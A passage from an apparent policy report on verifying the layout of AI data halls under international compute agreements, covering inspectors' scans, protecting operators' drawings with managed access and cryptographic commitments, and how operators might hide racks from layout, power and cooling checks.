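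Each source also has a gap. An attestation identifies a chip but does not show which room it is in, and an undeclared chip need not produce one. A door log covers only doors with a reader. A camera may miss servers carried in one at a time in boxes that look like any other delivery. Inspectors would still have to check the building for unlisted doors and confirm that each camera covers its intended area.

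Some of this technology is already on sale, and Aarne argues that operators have commercial reasons to adopt it, because customers and regulators could check their security claims. He also says the complete system needs more research and precise standards before governments could require it or make agreements about it. His talk proposed the system but reported no trial. A modest start would be to sign the log entries and link each one to the entry before it, so that nobody could later delete the record of a night's work without breaking the chain.

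### The first model of an existing hall

Many halls would already be running when an agreement began, and no inspector would have seen their foundations or open walls. The first reference model would matter more for these halls than any later check, because if a false wall already hid a room during the first scan, the wall would become part of the model. The software would then colour it green, as a match, on every later visit.

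The inspectorate could use the operator's drawings as a provisional model. The JRC's software can convert a digital building model into a reference, so inspectors could walk through the hall and see at once where it differs from the plan. This would be quicker than starting without a model, and Brost and colleagues advise against starting without one. But if the operator's drawings included a false wall, the comparison might show no difference. Inspectors would therefore also need their own static scan of the whole hall, the closure test, a search for unlisted openings and a trace of every circuit that leaves the switchgear.

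Inspectors could fill some of the gap in the record with older evidence. Builders often photograph their work for insurance or payment, and archived satellite images may show the excavation. Using radar and opening a sample of panels would cover part of what remains. Inspectors should mark each item in the model as seen, supported only by documents, or unknown, so that later inspectors do not mistake an assumption for a measurement.

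Inspectors could then take advantage of rack replacement. When the operator clears a row, they can examine the floor beneath it and the wall behind it with little extra interruption to the computing. If the operator replaced every rack within four years, inspectors could examine the floor under all 160 positions in that time. Slabs and foundations would stay uncertain for longer. Until inspectors had resolved the unknown items, they would have reason to visit an old hall more often than one they had watched being built.

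## Letting inspectors check drawings without giving them away

A complete and current record of a data hall would help an attacker as much as an inspector. Operators would resist handing one over, and States might refuse to sign an agreement that ignored the operators' objection.

### What the drawings could give away

A saboteur could use the power and cooling diagrams to find the breaker or pump whose failure would shut down the most computers. A spy could use the floor plan and topology to find the storage that holds finished models and the cables that lead to it. A competitor would learn how the operator connects and cools its accelerators and, from the planned changes, how fast it intends to grow.

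In its study of security standards, the Foundation for American Innovation singles out the management network, which controls the machines and updates their built-in software, because an attacker who broke into it could spread across the whole cluster. It also singles out checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training so that they can resume after a failure. Anyone who steals a checkpoint has a copy of the model. The right-hand column of this table is an inference from the checks that inspectors would make.

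| Detail | Why the operator would protect it | What inspectors need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Management network | Control of it can spread from machine to machine | Where each cable ends, but no passwords, addresses or software |
| Checkpoint storage | A checkpoint is a portable copy of the model | That the cabinets hold storage and no accelerators |
| Power and cooling controls | A saboteur could shut down the hall | Routes and ratings, but no control settings |
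| Cameras, locks and alarms | An intruder could plan a way past them | Only that they do not hide a door or an opening |
| Distance from racks to outer walls | A spy could choose where to listen for stray radio signals | All of it, because the closure test needs every dimension |

The last row is the awkward one, since inspectors cannot look for hidden rooms without measuring the visible ones.

A laser scan makes the problem worse because it records everything in view. A scan made to check one wall also records the cameras, rack models and cable routes in the room. Inspectors who only walked through the hall would forget most of these details, but an analyst could search a copy of the scan years later for something unrelated to the inspection. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that even inspectors who come only to confirm the amount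 of computing could accidentally learn which security systems a data centre has.

The hall's location may also be secret. According to *Verification for International AI Governance*, armed forces that depend on AI chips will not want other States to know where all of them are. The report describes a way to monitor hardware without revealing its exact location, but this would not help with a layout check, because inspectors must be in the building. If the hall were inside a military base, inspectors might learn more from crossing the base than from seeing the drawings. The report also recommends keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible.

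The operator has a strong case for keeping the details secret, but a weaker one for the building as a whole, because satellites can already see a large site and contractors and utilities hold many of its drawings. States have accepted comparable risks before. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that nearly all States disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. They also let inspectors work close to secret equipment.

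### How nuclear and arms-control inspectors work around secrets

Treaties deal with this objection through managed access, which sets agreed limits on what inspectors may see and gives them other ways to check what they came to check.

| Limit | Rule or agreement behind it | Possible version for a data hall |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive drawings stay on the State's premises | INFCIRC/153, provided that the IAEA can easily examine them again | A cabinet at the hall with seals from both sides |
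| The State's representatives escort inspectors | INFCIRC/153, provided that they do not delay the inspectors | The operator's technicians come along |
| Inspectors treat a secret process step as a closed box | INFCIRC/153, which allows a special accounting area around it | Inspectors measure the power, coolant and cables that enter a locked cage |
| The State restricts access to sensitive places on a wider site | The Additional Protocol, provided that the IAEA can still give credible assurance that nothing undeclared is there | The operator offers another way to check a room it wants to keep closed |
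| The State covers equipment, logs off computers and lets inspectors pick rooms at random | The Chemical Weapons Convention's rules for challenge inspections | Covers over screens and labels, with rooms chosen on the day |
| Inspectors count warheads under covers | New START, between the United States and Russia | Inspectors count and measure covered racks |

Most of these rules pair the limit with a condition that protects the inspectors. Without one, an operator could call any room sensitive and keep it closed.

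Uranium enrichment plants offer the closest precedent. Their centrifuges are joined by pipes in long rows called cascades. An operator might produce uranium for weapons by changing the pipework. Inspectors therefore need to see the pipes, but the centrifuge design is a secret that could help other States build their own.

The compromise came from the Hexapartite Safeguards Project, which developed the first model safeguards approach for centrifuge enrichment plants. Inspectors may enter the cascade halls without notice, but only a limited number of times. They look for rearranged cascades, extra valves and places where someone could add or remove uranium. The IAEA's 2019 guide *International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants* suggests agreed routes that keep the centrifuge technology out of sight but let inspectors see the necessary pipes. Operators may curtain off or cover equipment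 only where restricting access would not protect the secret well enough. If a pipe must cross a space closed to inspectors, it should be continuous and have no valves there, and sensors can alert the agency when someone opens an access panel.

A data hall could have a similar route along the aisles, the cable trays and the outer walls. But an operator who knows the route also knows what inspectors will never see from it, so inspectors should be able to leave it to visit a few places they choose on the day. A cover that hides the front of a rack could also hide a second rack behind it, so inspectors would have to measure the covered object and check the cables that supply it. The IAEA guide is advice to designers and gives no figures on how often limited access causes inspectors to miss something.

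Keeping drawings on site can also slow inspectors down. Bean and colleagues list portable reference material among inspectors' greatest needs. Suppose the document room in the example hall is five minutes from the racks. Thirty round trips to check details would take five hours, most of a working day. Inspectors would probably make fewer trips and rely on memory instead, which is risky among rows of identical racks. A tablet that holds only the drawings for that day's rooms, and that both sides lock away afterwards, would avoid most of the walking.

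### Committing to a drawing without showing it

An operator can also commit to the contents of a drawing before showing it to anyone. It keeps the file and gives the inspectorate a hash of it, a short code of perhaps 256 bits called the commitment. If the operator later shows the file, inspectors can apply the same hash function and check whether the result matches the commitment. According to *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025), the physicist Richard Garwin proposed this method for arms control in 1990, to be used in declarations of NATO and Soviet forces in Europe.

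If a single code covered the whole file, the operator would have to reveal all of it or none of it. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) avoids this with a data structure called a Merkle tree. Its example is a declaration of North Korea's nuclear sites. A grid of 151,200 points covers the country, and every point has its own entry, including the empty ones, so North Korea could reveal one site without revealing the others.

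The same method would work for the example hall with a grid of one-metre squares:

1. The operator writes an entry m for each of the 2,400 squares, adds a secret random number r, and computes the hash H(r, m). It adds blank entries to bring the total to 4,096, which is 2¹².
2. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair again, H(left, right). After 12 rounds, a single hash remains, called the root, and the operator gives it to the inspectorate.
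3. The two sides choose squares at random. Each commits to a number, both reveal their numbers, and the sum determines the choice, so neither side can steer it.
4. For each chosen square, the operator shows the entry, its random number and the 12 other hashes needed to recompute the root. These hashes take up 384 bytes and reveal nothing about the other squares.
5. Inspectors check that the root matches, then go to the square and compare it with the entry.

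The secret random numbers prevent guessing. Without them, inspectors could compute the hash of "empty floor" and find every square that matches. Philippe and colleagues also include a random number from the inspectors, so inspectors can tell that the declaring State made the commitment after receiving that number. An entry can contain the hash of a more detailed file, so the operator could first reveal what a room is for, and then its list of circuits only if inspectors need it.

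Public random numbers are another way to choose the squares. UNIDIR's *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) suggests them for a State that limits its missiles without a treaty partner and wants to show that randomly selected silos are empty.

A matching hash proves that a file is unchanged, but not that the drawing in it is accurate. If the operator left a hidden room off the plan before computing the hashes, they would all still match, and only a visit could reveal the room. The 14-rack space in the earlier example covers 42 of the 2,400 squares, so inspectors would have to open and visit about 164 random squares for a 95 per cent chance of choosing at least one of the 42. They would also have to insist on reaching the exact spot, because a false wall might block the way.

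The commitment is still useful when inspectors find something odd, such as a pipe through a storeroom wall. They can ask the operator to open the entry for that square, and the operator cannot quietly add the pipe to the plan and claim it was there all along.

The operator reveals more with each sample. A sample of 1,020 cables from the example hall's list would reveal 3 per cent of it, but twelve such samples would reveal about 30 per cent if the list stayed the same. Sampling also cannot replace the closure test, which needs the area of every room.

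Both sides have to trust the hash function. Researchers once produced two different PDFs that had the same code under SHA-1, an older function. An operator who could do that with floor plans could commit to one and show the other. Philippe and colleagues recommend combining several functions, so that each side can choose one it trusts. The commitment then stays binding if at least one function is sound.

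### A scanner that never leaves the hall

Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries could fly over one another's territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. An inspectorate could limit a laser scanner in a similar way, by having it report only what has changed since the last visit.

The two sides would agree on a simple, published scanner design and buy several identical units. Each side would pick a few at random to take apart, and they would use one of the rest. Baker and colleagues recommend similar precautions for network taps and power sensors, though they call them challenging. The scanner and the reference model would stay at the hall in a cabinet sealed by both sides. During a visit, the scanner would compare the new scan with the model and print a list of differences, giving the position and size of each. The operator would read the list before the inspectors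 took it away.

The list would still reveal innocent changes, such as a new row of racks. A rigged scanner could also hide a message in it. Limiting the list's length would be poor protection, because a map showing whether anything stands on each square metre of the example hall needs only one bit per square metre, or 300 bytes in total. The operator would do better to insist on a fixed format with rounded positions, which leaves little room for hidden data.

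Taking scanners apart may not reveal whether their chips have been tampered with. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* cites a survey by Ilhan and colleagues (2026), who found that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary, because someone can alter a chip during design, manufacture or packaging. The paper therefore avoids any processor that both sides must trust. In its traffic monitor, glass splitters copy the light in a fibre so that the operator can check exactly what the inspectorate receives.

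A scanner could send its raw measurements to two computers, one supplied by each side, and the inspectors would investigate if the computers produced different lists. Both computers would have to stay in the cabinet because each would hold a full scan of the hall. They would still rely on the same sensor, so comparing their lists would not reveal false measurements from it.

An operator might swap the reference model between visits, block part of the scanner's view or tamper with the sensor. A commitment to the model would expose a swap. Inspectors could test the sensor by leaning a box of their own against a wall and checking whether it appears on the list. Even if nobody tampered with the scanner, analysts at headquarters could not return to the raw scan when new intelligence raised a question.

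### A computer that both sides trust

Some desk checks need the complete drawings, and the two sides could run those checks on an isolated computer. Baker and colleagues propose "trusted clusters" for checking AI workloads. The inspectorate would supply, guard and operate the machines. The operator would control the room around them, block radio signals and unauthorised wires, and make sure nobody left with a storage device.

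Checking drawings takes far less computing than running AI workloads. An ordinary laptop could check all 34,560 links in the example hall's compute network in seconds, so the two sides could choose an old, simple machine and destroy its storage afterwards. The operator would load the full drawings, and the computer would confirm that they match the earlier commitment. It would then run the desk review's arithmetic and consistency checks. The inspectors would receive either a pass or a short list of failures.

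Each answer reveals a little about the drawings. If inspectors could ask whether each square contains a rack, they could map the hall with 2,400 questions. The two sides should therefore agree on the tests in advance and limit follow-up questions. But fixed tests find only the problems their designers anticipated. A human auditor could follow up on anything odd but would remember the drawings. Baker and colleagues raise the possibility of using AI agents, whose memory the two sides could erase, but in 2025 they were unsure when such agents would be reliable enough.

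As in any desk review, false drawings that agree with one another would pass, so inspectors would have to enter their own measurements from the hall. They could test the software by giving it invented halls with known faults and seeing whether it finds the faults.

A locked reading room would be simpler. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes one for sensitive technical files, in which reviewers work on a separate network, cannot copy files or capture the screen, and have all their actions logged. Reviewers can still remember what they see. A reading room and a commitment would probably be the best combination for a first agreement, because neither requires new hardware, while the special scanner would still need development and hostile testing.

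### Who should do the inspecting

How much protection the drawings need depends on who reads them. A rival State has the strongest motive both to find violations and to steal what it sees, and it can compare the hall with its own intelligence. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted the risk of theft when they inspected each other's missiles, partly because the exposure was mutual. Mutual exposure protects less if one side has many more data halls, or better ones.

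An international body would probably worry operators less. Baker and colleagues expect States to find it easier to trust a third party to act in good faith, but they warn that it may take longer to set up and would lack a major State's intelligence services. The IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. A neutral organisation can still send an inspector from a rival State, since the IAEA, for example, recruits inspectors from many countries. Under INFCIRC/153, the IAEA needs a State's consent to the inspectors it assigns there, and a data-hall agreement could copy this rule. Baker and colleagues mention a compromise for staff interviews, in which a national verification office hires citizens of third countries. The office could also send them to inspect buildings.

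A private auditor could start soonest. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists legal safeguards that businesses already use, including non-disclosure agreements, liability for leaks and professional penalties. Companies planning a merger also use "clean teams", people who may read confidential files but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. Liability and professional penalties can deter an auditing firm that wants to stay in business, but they would hardly deter a foreign intelligence service that had recruited one of the firm's employees.

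A private auditor's main weakness is credibility. If the operator chooses and pays the firm, a rival State has little reason to believe a clean report, especially when the firm depends on the operator's government for its licence. Private auditors would suit trials of the questionnaire and the reading room before any treaty exists. For an agreement between the United States and China, inspectors from each side would be more convincing. The drawings would stay on site, and the same limits would apply in both countries. An international body would make more sense once many States had joined, since most could not afford to inspect all the others.

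## What layout checks would catch and what they would miss

The fullest published assessment of DIV for data halls is three sentences in a RAND working paper by Baker and colleagues, which had not yet been formally peer reviewed. They class DIV as one of 15 "supplementary" mechanisms, along with satellite images, security cameras and financial audits. A mechanism is supplementary if it cannot fully settle any of the claims an inspectorate has to confirm, or if a violator could clearly get round it even when inspectors carry it out well.

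Baker and colleagues do not say which reason applies to DIV, but both could. They divide verification into five claims. The right-hand column of this table is an inference about what DIV adds to each.

| Claim to confirm | What a verified layout contributes |
|---|---|
| The operator did the computing it declared | Nothing directly |
| The declared computing follows the rules | Nothing |
| The declared chips did no undeclared computing | Where meters and network taps have to go |
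| No known data centre contains a hidden cluster | A search of rooms, power supplies and openings |
| No hidden cluster exists anywhere else | Only signs of a cable or feed that leaves the site |

DIV therefore checks one claim well, but an operator could still evade it by truthfully declaring a room as storage, passing the inspection, and filling the room with racks a month later.

Baker and colleagues contrast the supplementary mechanisms with six "layers", each of which could in principle confirm all five claims. The layers are security features in the chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. For each layer, they could outline a plausible defence against every evasion they identified. But they expect that violators could circumvent the chip features, taps and sensors until much more research is done. DIV ranks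 below these technologies partly because Baker and colleagues are judging the technologies by their potential.

### Whether evasion sets off a stronger check

Baker and colleagues still see a use for weak checks, because avoiding one may expose a violator to a stronger one. For example, a State might build a data centre underwater to hide it from satellites. It would then need one of the few companies with experience of such work, and someone there might reveal the project.

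*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) has since examined this example more closely. It considers a submerged cluster equivalent to 100,000 H100s, drawing 150 to 200 MW. Only about 60 ships lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the power cables the cluster would need. Inspectors could track those ships and watch the few shipyards able to build the pressure vessels. Repairs would also bring ships back to the site. Teague and colleagues therefore think detection is most likely during construction and maintenance, which supports the argument by Baker and colleagues.

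However, Teague and colleagues also conclude that a State would find it easier to use a mine or an ordinary industrial building, where deliveries and staff would attract little attention. Baker and colleagues anticipate this and argue that it would still cost more and involve more accomplices than building openly. That is probably true, but a violator would look for the option least likely to be detected, so the underwater example makes the argument look stronger than it is.

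The argument is stronger for a hidden room in a declared hall. Builders would have to put up the false wall, electricians connect the power, and pipefitters connect the coolant. Suppose, for illustration, that 12 people knew about the room and each had an independent 5 per cent chance of telling inspectors. The chance that at least one would tell them is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46 per cent. But workers who fear the same employer may all stay silent. Still, Baker and colleagues expect that people who build and maintain data centres may remain necessary even if AI takes over much of the engineering.

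Repairs would also risk exposing a hidden cluster. Teague and colleagues cite Meta's training of Llama 3, in which 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. At the same rate per accelerator, a hidden cluster of 1,008 would have an interruption about every two days. Not every interruption needs a repair by hand, but technicians would have to enter the room regularly, and cameras or door logs might show where they went.

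### Fourteen hidden racks

The hidden room in the example hall holds 14 racks with 1,008 accelerators. The figures below are illustrative.

| Evidence | Check that could reveal it | How the operator could avoid the check |
|---|---|---|
| 42 m² of floor space | Closure test, with an error of about 5 m² | Put the racks in a basement or another building |
| About 2.2 MW, including cooling | Power balance, with an alarm at 0.96 MW | Bypass the meter, or label the circuit as cooling |
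| 1.82 MW of heat | Heat balance, with an alarm at 0.93 MW | Install separate cooling |
| Power cables and coolant pipes | Search for undeclared openings | Hide the openings behind equipment |
| 1,008 cables, if the racks join the compute network | Port counts and cable tracing | Leave the racks unconnected |

The cable check would be the easiest for the operator to avoid, because the hidden racks can train a model without the declared ones. Under the assumptions used earlier for the MIRI draft, the hidden racks would pass the prohibited threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days.

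Avoiding the other checks would leave more evidence. Separate cooling for 1.82 MW would need at least two air-cooled chillers of the size that Koopmanschap and Barten describe. These are long boxes that stand on the roof or on a concrete pad. They would look ordinary in a satellite image of a data centre, but inspectors could count them and compare the number with the cooling diagram. The operator could probably evade any one check, but to evade all of them it would need a separate power supply, separate cooling and a space that inspectors never measure, which together come close to a second data centre.

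Twelve days is also short enough to fit between visits. Even if the operator removed the racks before the next visit, inspectors could still find the room, its power feed and its pipes.

Whether the hidden racks count as a violation depends on the agreement. Baker and colleagues consider rules on "large-scale" computing, which they define as thousands of high-end chips running for several months. A cluster of 1,008 accelerators running for 12 days would fall below that scale, so an inspectorate designed around their definition might reasonably not look for it. It would, however, be a serious breach of the MIRI draft.

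### A forbidden workload on declared racks

DIV would find nothing wrong if the operator trained a forbidden model on the 11,520 declared accelerators in a hall with no hidden room. The floor plan would be correct, every cable would be on the list, and the power figures would balance because the rack meters would record the electricity as normal rack consumption.

The declared racks have more than 11 times as many accelerators as the hidden room. On the same assumptions, they would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a day, so for this agreement they could be the most dangerous computers in the hall.

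DIV would also miss an upgrade to faster accelerators if the operator kept the same cabinets, ports and power limits. Inspectors would have to open the racks and check serial numbers against the hardware inventory. If the new accelerators drew more power, the balance for the whole hall would still close, so inspectors would also have to compare each rack's consumption with its declared rating.

To find a forbidden workload, the inspectorate has to account for what the chips did. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing sensor readings with the declared work. Undeclared computing might make the declared jobs look unnecessarily slow or make the chips use more power than those jobs need. Scher and Thiergart describe the aim as showing that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation.

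For the example hall, that would require high accuracy. The declared accelerators provide about 8.3 million accelerator-hours in a 30-day month. Reaching 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 280,000 of these, or 3.4 per cent. An inspectorate that could explain only 95 per cent of the hall's computing would leave enough unexplained for a prohibited training run. Baker and colleagues accept that sensors suit agreements in which a small undeclared share is not a major concern.

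The calculation also depends on the layout. The 14 hidden racks would add about 726,000 accelerator-hours a month, more than twice the amount needed for the run, and none of those hours would appear in the accounts. A verified layout gives inspectors more confidence in the total they are trying to explain, but it does not show how the operator used the chips.

### Why the miss rates do not simply multiply

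Suppose the closure test misses a hidden room 30 per cent of the time, the power balance misses it 20 per cent of the time, and the search for openings misses it 40 per cent of the time. If the three checks fail independently, the chance that all of them miss the room is

0.3 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.024

or 2.4 per cent. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, compare a combination of imperfect methods to Swiss cheese, in which the strengths of one method cover the weaknesses of another. The comparison assumes that the holes in the slices do not line up.

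A consistent set of forged drawings could hide a room from checks of floor area, power and wall openings. If the floor plan shows a thick structural wall where the room is, inspectors may count the room as wall. If the single-line diagram labels the room's circuit as a chiller, they may count its power as cooling. If the penetration schedule lists the room's pipes as part of that chiller's loop, the openings will match the record.

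Suppose operators with hidden rooms have such drawings in one case out of ten, and the forgeries defeat all three checks. To keep the overall miss rates at 30, 20 and 40 per cent, the rates in the other nine cases must be about 22, 11 and 33 per cent. If the checks are independent in those cases, the combined chance of a miss is

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.22 × 0.11 × 0.33 ≈ 0.107

or more than four times the first estimate. In the worst case it would be 20 per cent, since all three checks cannot fail more often than the power balance does.

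Dependence between checks can also help inspectors. An operator that runs a generator to evade the power-balance check has to bring in fuel, which makes other checks more likely to catch it. If this happened often enough, the combined chance of a miss would be below 2.4 per cent. Baker and colleagues similarly argue that evading a weak check may set off a stronger one.

Inspectors can make the checks more independent by relying on their own measurements and the utility's meter instead of the drawings. Separate teams could do the checks and compare results only afterwards, so that one team's mistaken explanation doesn't influence the others.

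Nobody has published miss rates for layout checks in data halls. Wasil and colleagues recommend exercises in which one group tries to evade a verification scheme and another tries to catch them. An inspectorate could do this in a real hall by hiding racks, forging the drawings and sending in several teams to inspect it. It should record how often each check fails and which checks fail together, because the separate rates are not enough to calculate the chance that all the checks fail at once.

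### Undeclared and scattered sites

Even a perfect layout check would leave an operator free to put its racks somewhere else. Baker and colleagues point out that a violator will break the claim that inspectors verify least well, so the overall chance of detection is roughly the chance of detecting that violation. If inspectors would find hidden racks 95 per cent of the time in a declared hall but only 40 per cent in an undeclared warehouse, the violator would choose the warehouse. Raising the detection rate in the hall to 99 per cent would make no difference, unless the warehouse were so slow or expensive to set up that the violator preferred the hall.

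Nuclear inspectors have the same problem, as Iraq showed in 1991, but they can also use environmental sampling to detect traces of undeclared nuclear activity. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) lists this among the IAEA's methods. Data-hall inspectors would have no equivalent, because computers leave no comparable residue.

Satellite imagery is a limited substitute. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an image classifier by Joshua Clymer that found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed the four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. If the operator moved the 14 racks and their cooling to a warehouse, their power draw would fall within that range. The sample is small, and intelligence agencies may do better. But if a State conceals a site, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, which could be larger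 than the whole example hall.

A violator could also divide the computers among many places. Scher and Thiergart expect attempts to evade a ban on large training runs to use sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each, working together, but the pieces could be much smaller. If an operator hid one rack in each of 70 declared halls like the example, it would have 5,040 hidden accelerators, about as many as one of those sites. Each rack would add about 156 kW, only a third of the error in its hall's power balance.

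Inspectors might still find the pattern by combining the halls' power balances. The 70 hidden racks would add 10.9 MW in total. If the errors in the balances were independent, the combined error would be √70 × 480 kW, or about 4 MW. The hidden power would be 2.7 times that, enough to trigger an alarm set at twice the error. But if meters from the same manufacturer were all wrong in the same direction, the errors would add up instead of partly cancelling, and inspectors would see nothing unusual.

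An inspectorate would therefore need to analyse an operator's or a State's halls together, much as the IAEA now does with a State's nuclear activities. Baker and colleagues also suggest setting the limit for each part of a verification scheme at perhaps half the overall limit, so that small violations in two parts cannot add up to a large one.

These checks would not help if the 70 racks were in 70 undeclared premises. Koopmanschap and Barten note that 100 kilowatts is a normal load for a mid-size commercial customer, and that there are millions of such customers. Baker and colleagues expect inspections to work poorly when computing is spread over many small sites, and consider whistleblowers and the tracking of chips from the factory onward more promising.

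### Continuous monitoring and the need for a baseline

Some researchers would give on-site inspection a smaller role. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari draw on a two-day research event in April 2026 and an Uppsala University database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms-control treaties. In these treaties, inspectors from international institutions used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors sent by States to check each other did.

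Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that a multilateral AI treaty should rely mainly on continuous monitoring, with on-site inspection as a backstop. The network would collect data from power grids, chip exports and cloud services, along with readings that operators share voluntarily. Inspectors would visit when the data showed an anomaly or a State requested it, and would also make routine visits to the most important facilities. Some anomalies would trigger a challenge inspection automatically, because States are often unwilling to accuse a country with a powerful ally.

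The treaty data make the proposal a reasonable starting point, but they record what negotiators agreed to, not how many violations each method caught. One advantage of the proposal is that a monitoring device might detect a forbidden workload, which a layout check would miss. Automatic triggers could also help inspectors catch short violations.

Automatic triggers work less well for a violation that began before the monitoring did. If the 14 hidden racks were already running when the inspectorate installed its meters, their 2.2 MW would be part of the normal reading and could stay constant for years without triggering an alert. Someone would have to establish how much power the hall should use before the system could recognise the extra load as suspicious.

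The devices also have to be in the right places. Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe how some 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years and watched every truck that left the gate. This would have failed if the factory had a second gate that the inspectors didn't know about. In a data hall, the equivalent could be an unlisted fibre that bypasses a tap, or a feed that bypasses a meter. Continuous monitoring may deserve most of the inspectorate's time once a hall is running, but inspectors should check the layout before monitoring starts, and again whenever building work could have opened a new route.

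When monitoring shows an anomaly, inspectors may need to repeat part of the layout check. According to Baker, the IAEA first asks the State for clarification and may then redo its measurements, sometimes with a process line shut down while inspectors recount the material. Data-hall inspectors could similarly ask the operator to switch off all the declared racks for an hour and explain any large remaining load. The operator would lose 11,520 accelerator-hours, and the test would work only without warning, because an operator who knew about it in advance could switch off the hidden racks too.

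Andersson Sundén and colleagues also warn that inspection procedures for AI would quickly become outdated. The Chemical Weapons Convention's protocols from 1997 still largely work, but AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months. Methods for measuring rooms and tracing feeds should last much longer than that, since walls and switchgear change slowly. Questions about rack power, cooling and network links would need revising more often. States could put those questions in a technical annex that the inspectorate can update without renegotiating the agreement.
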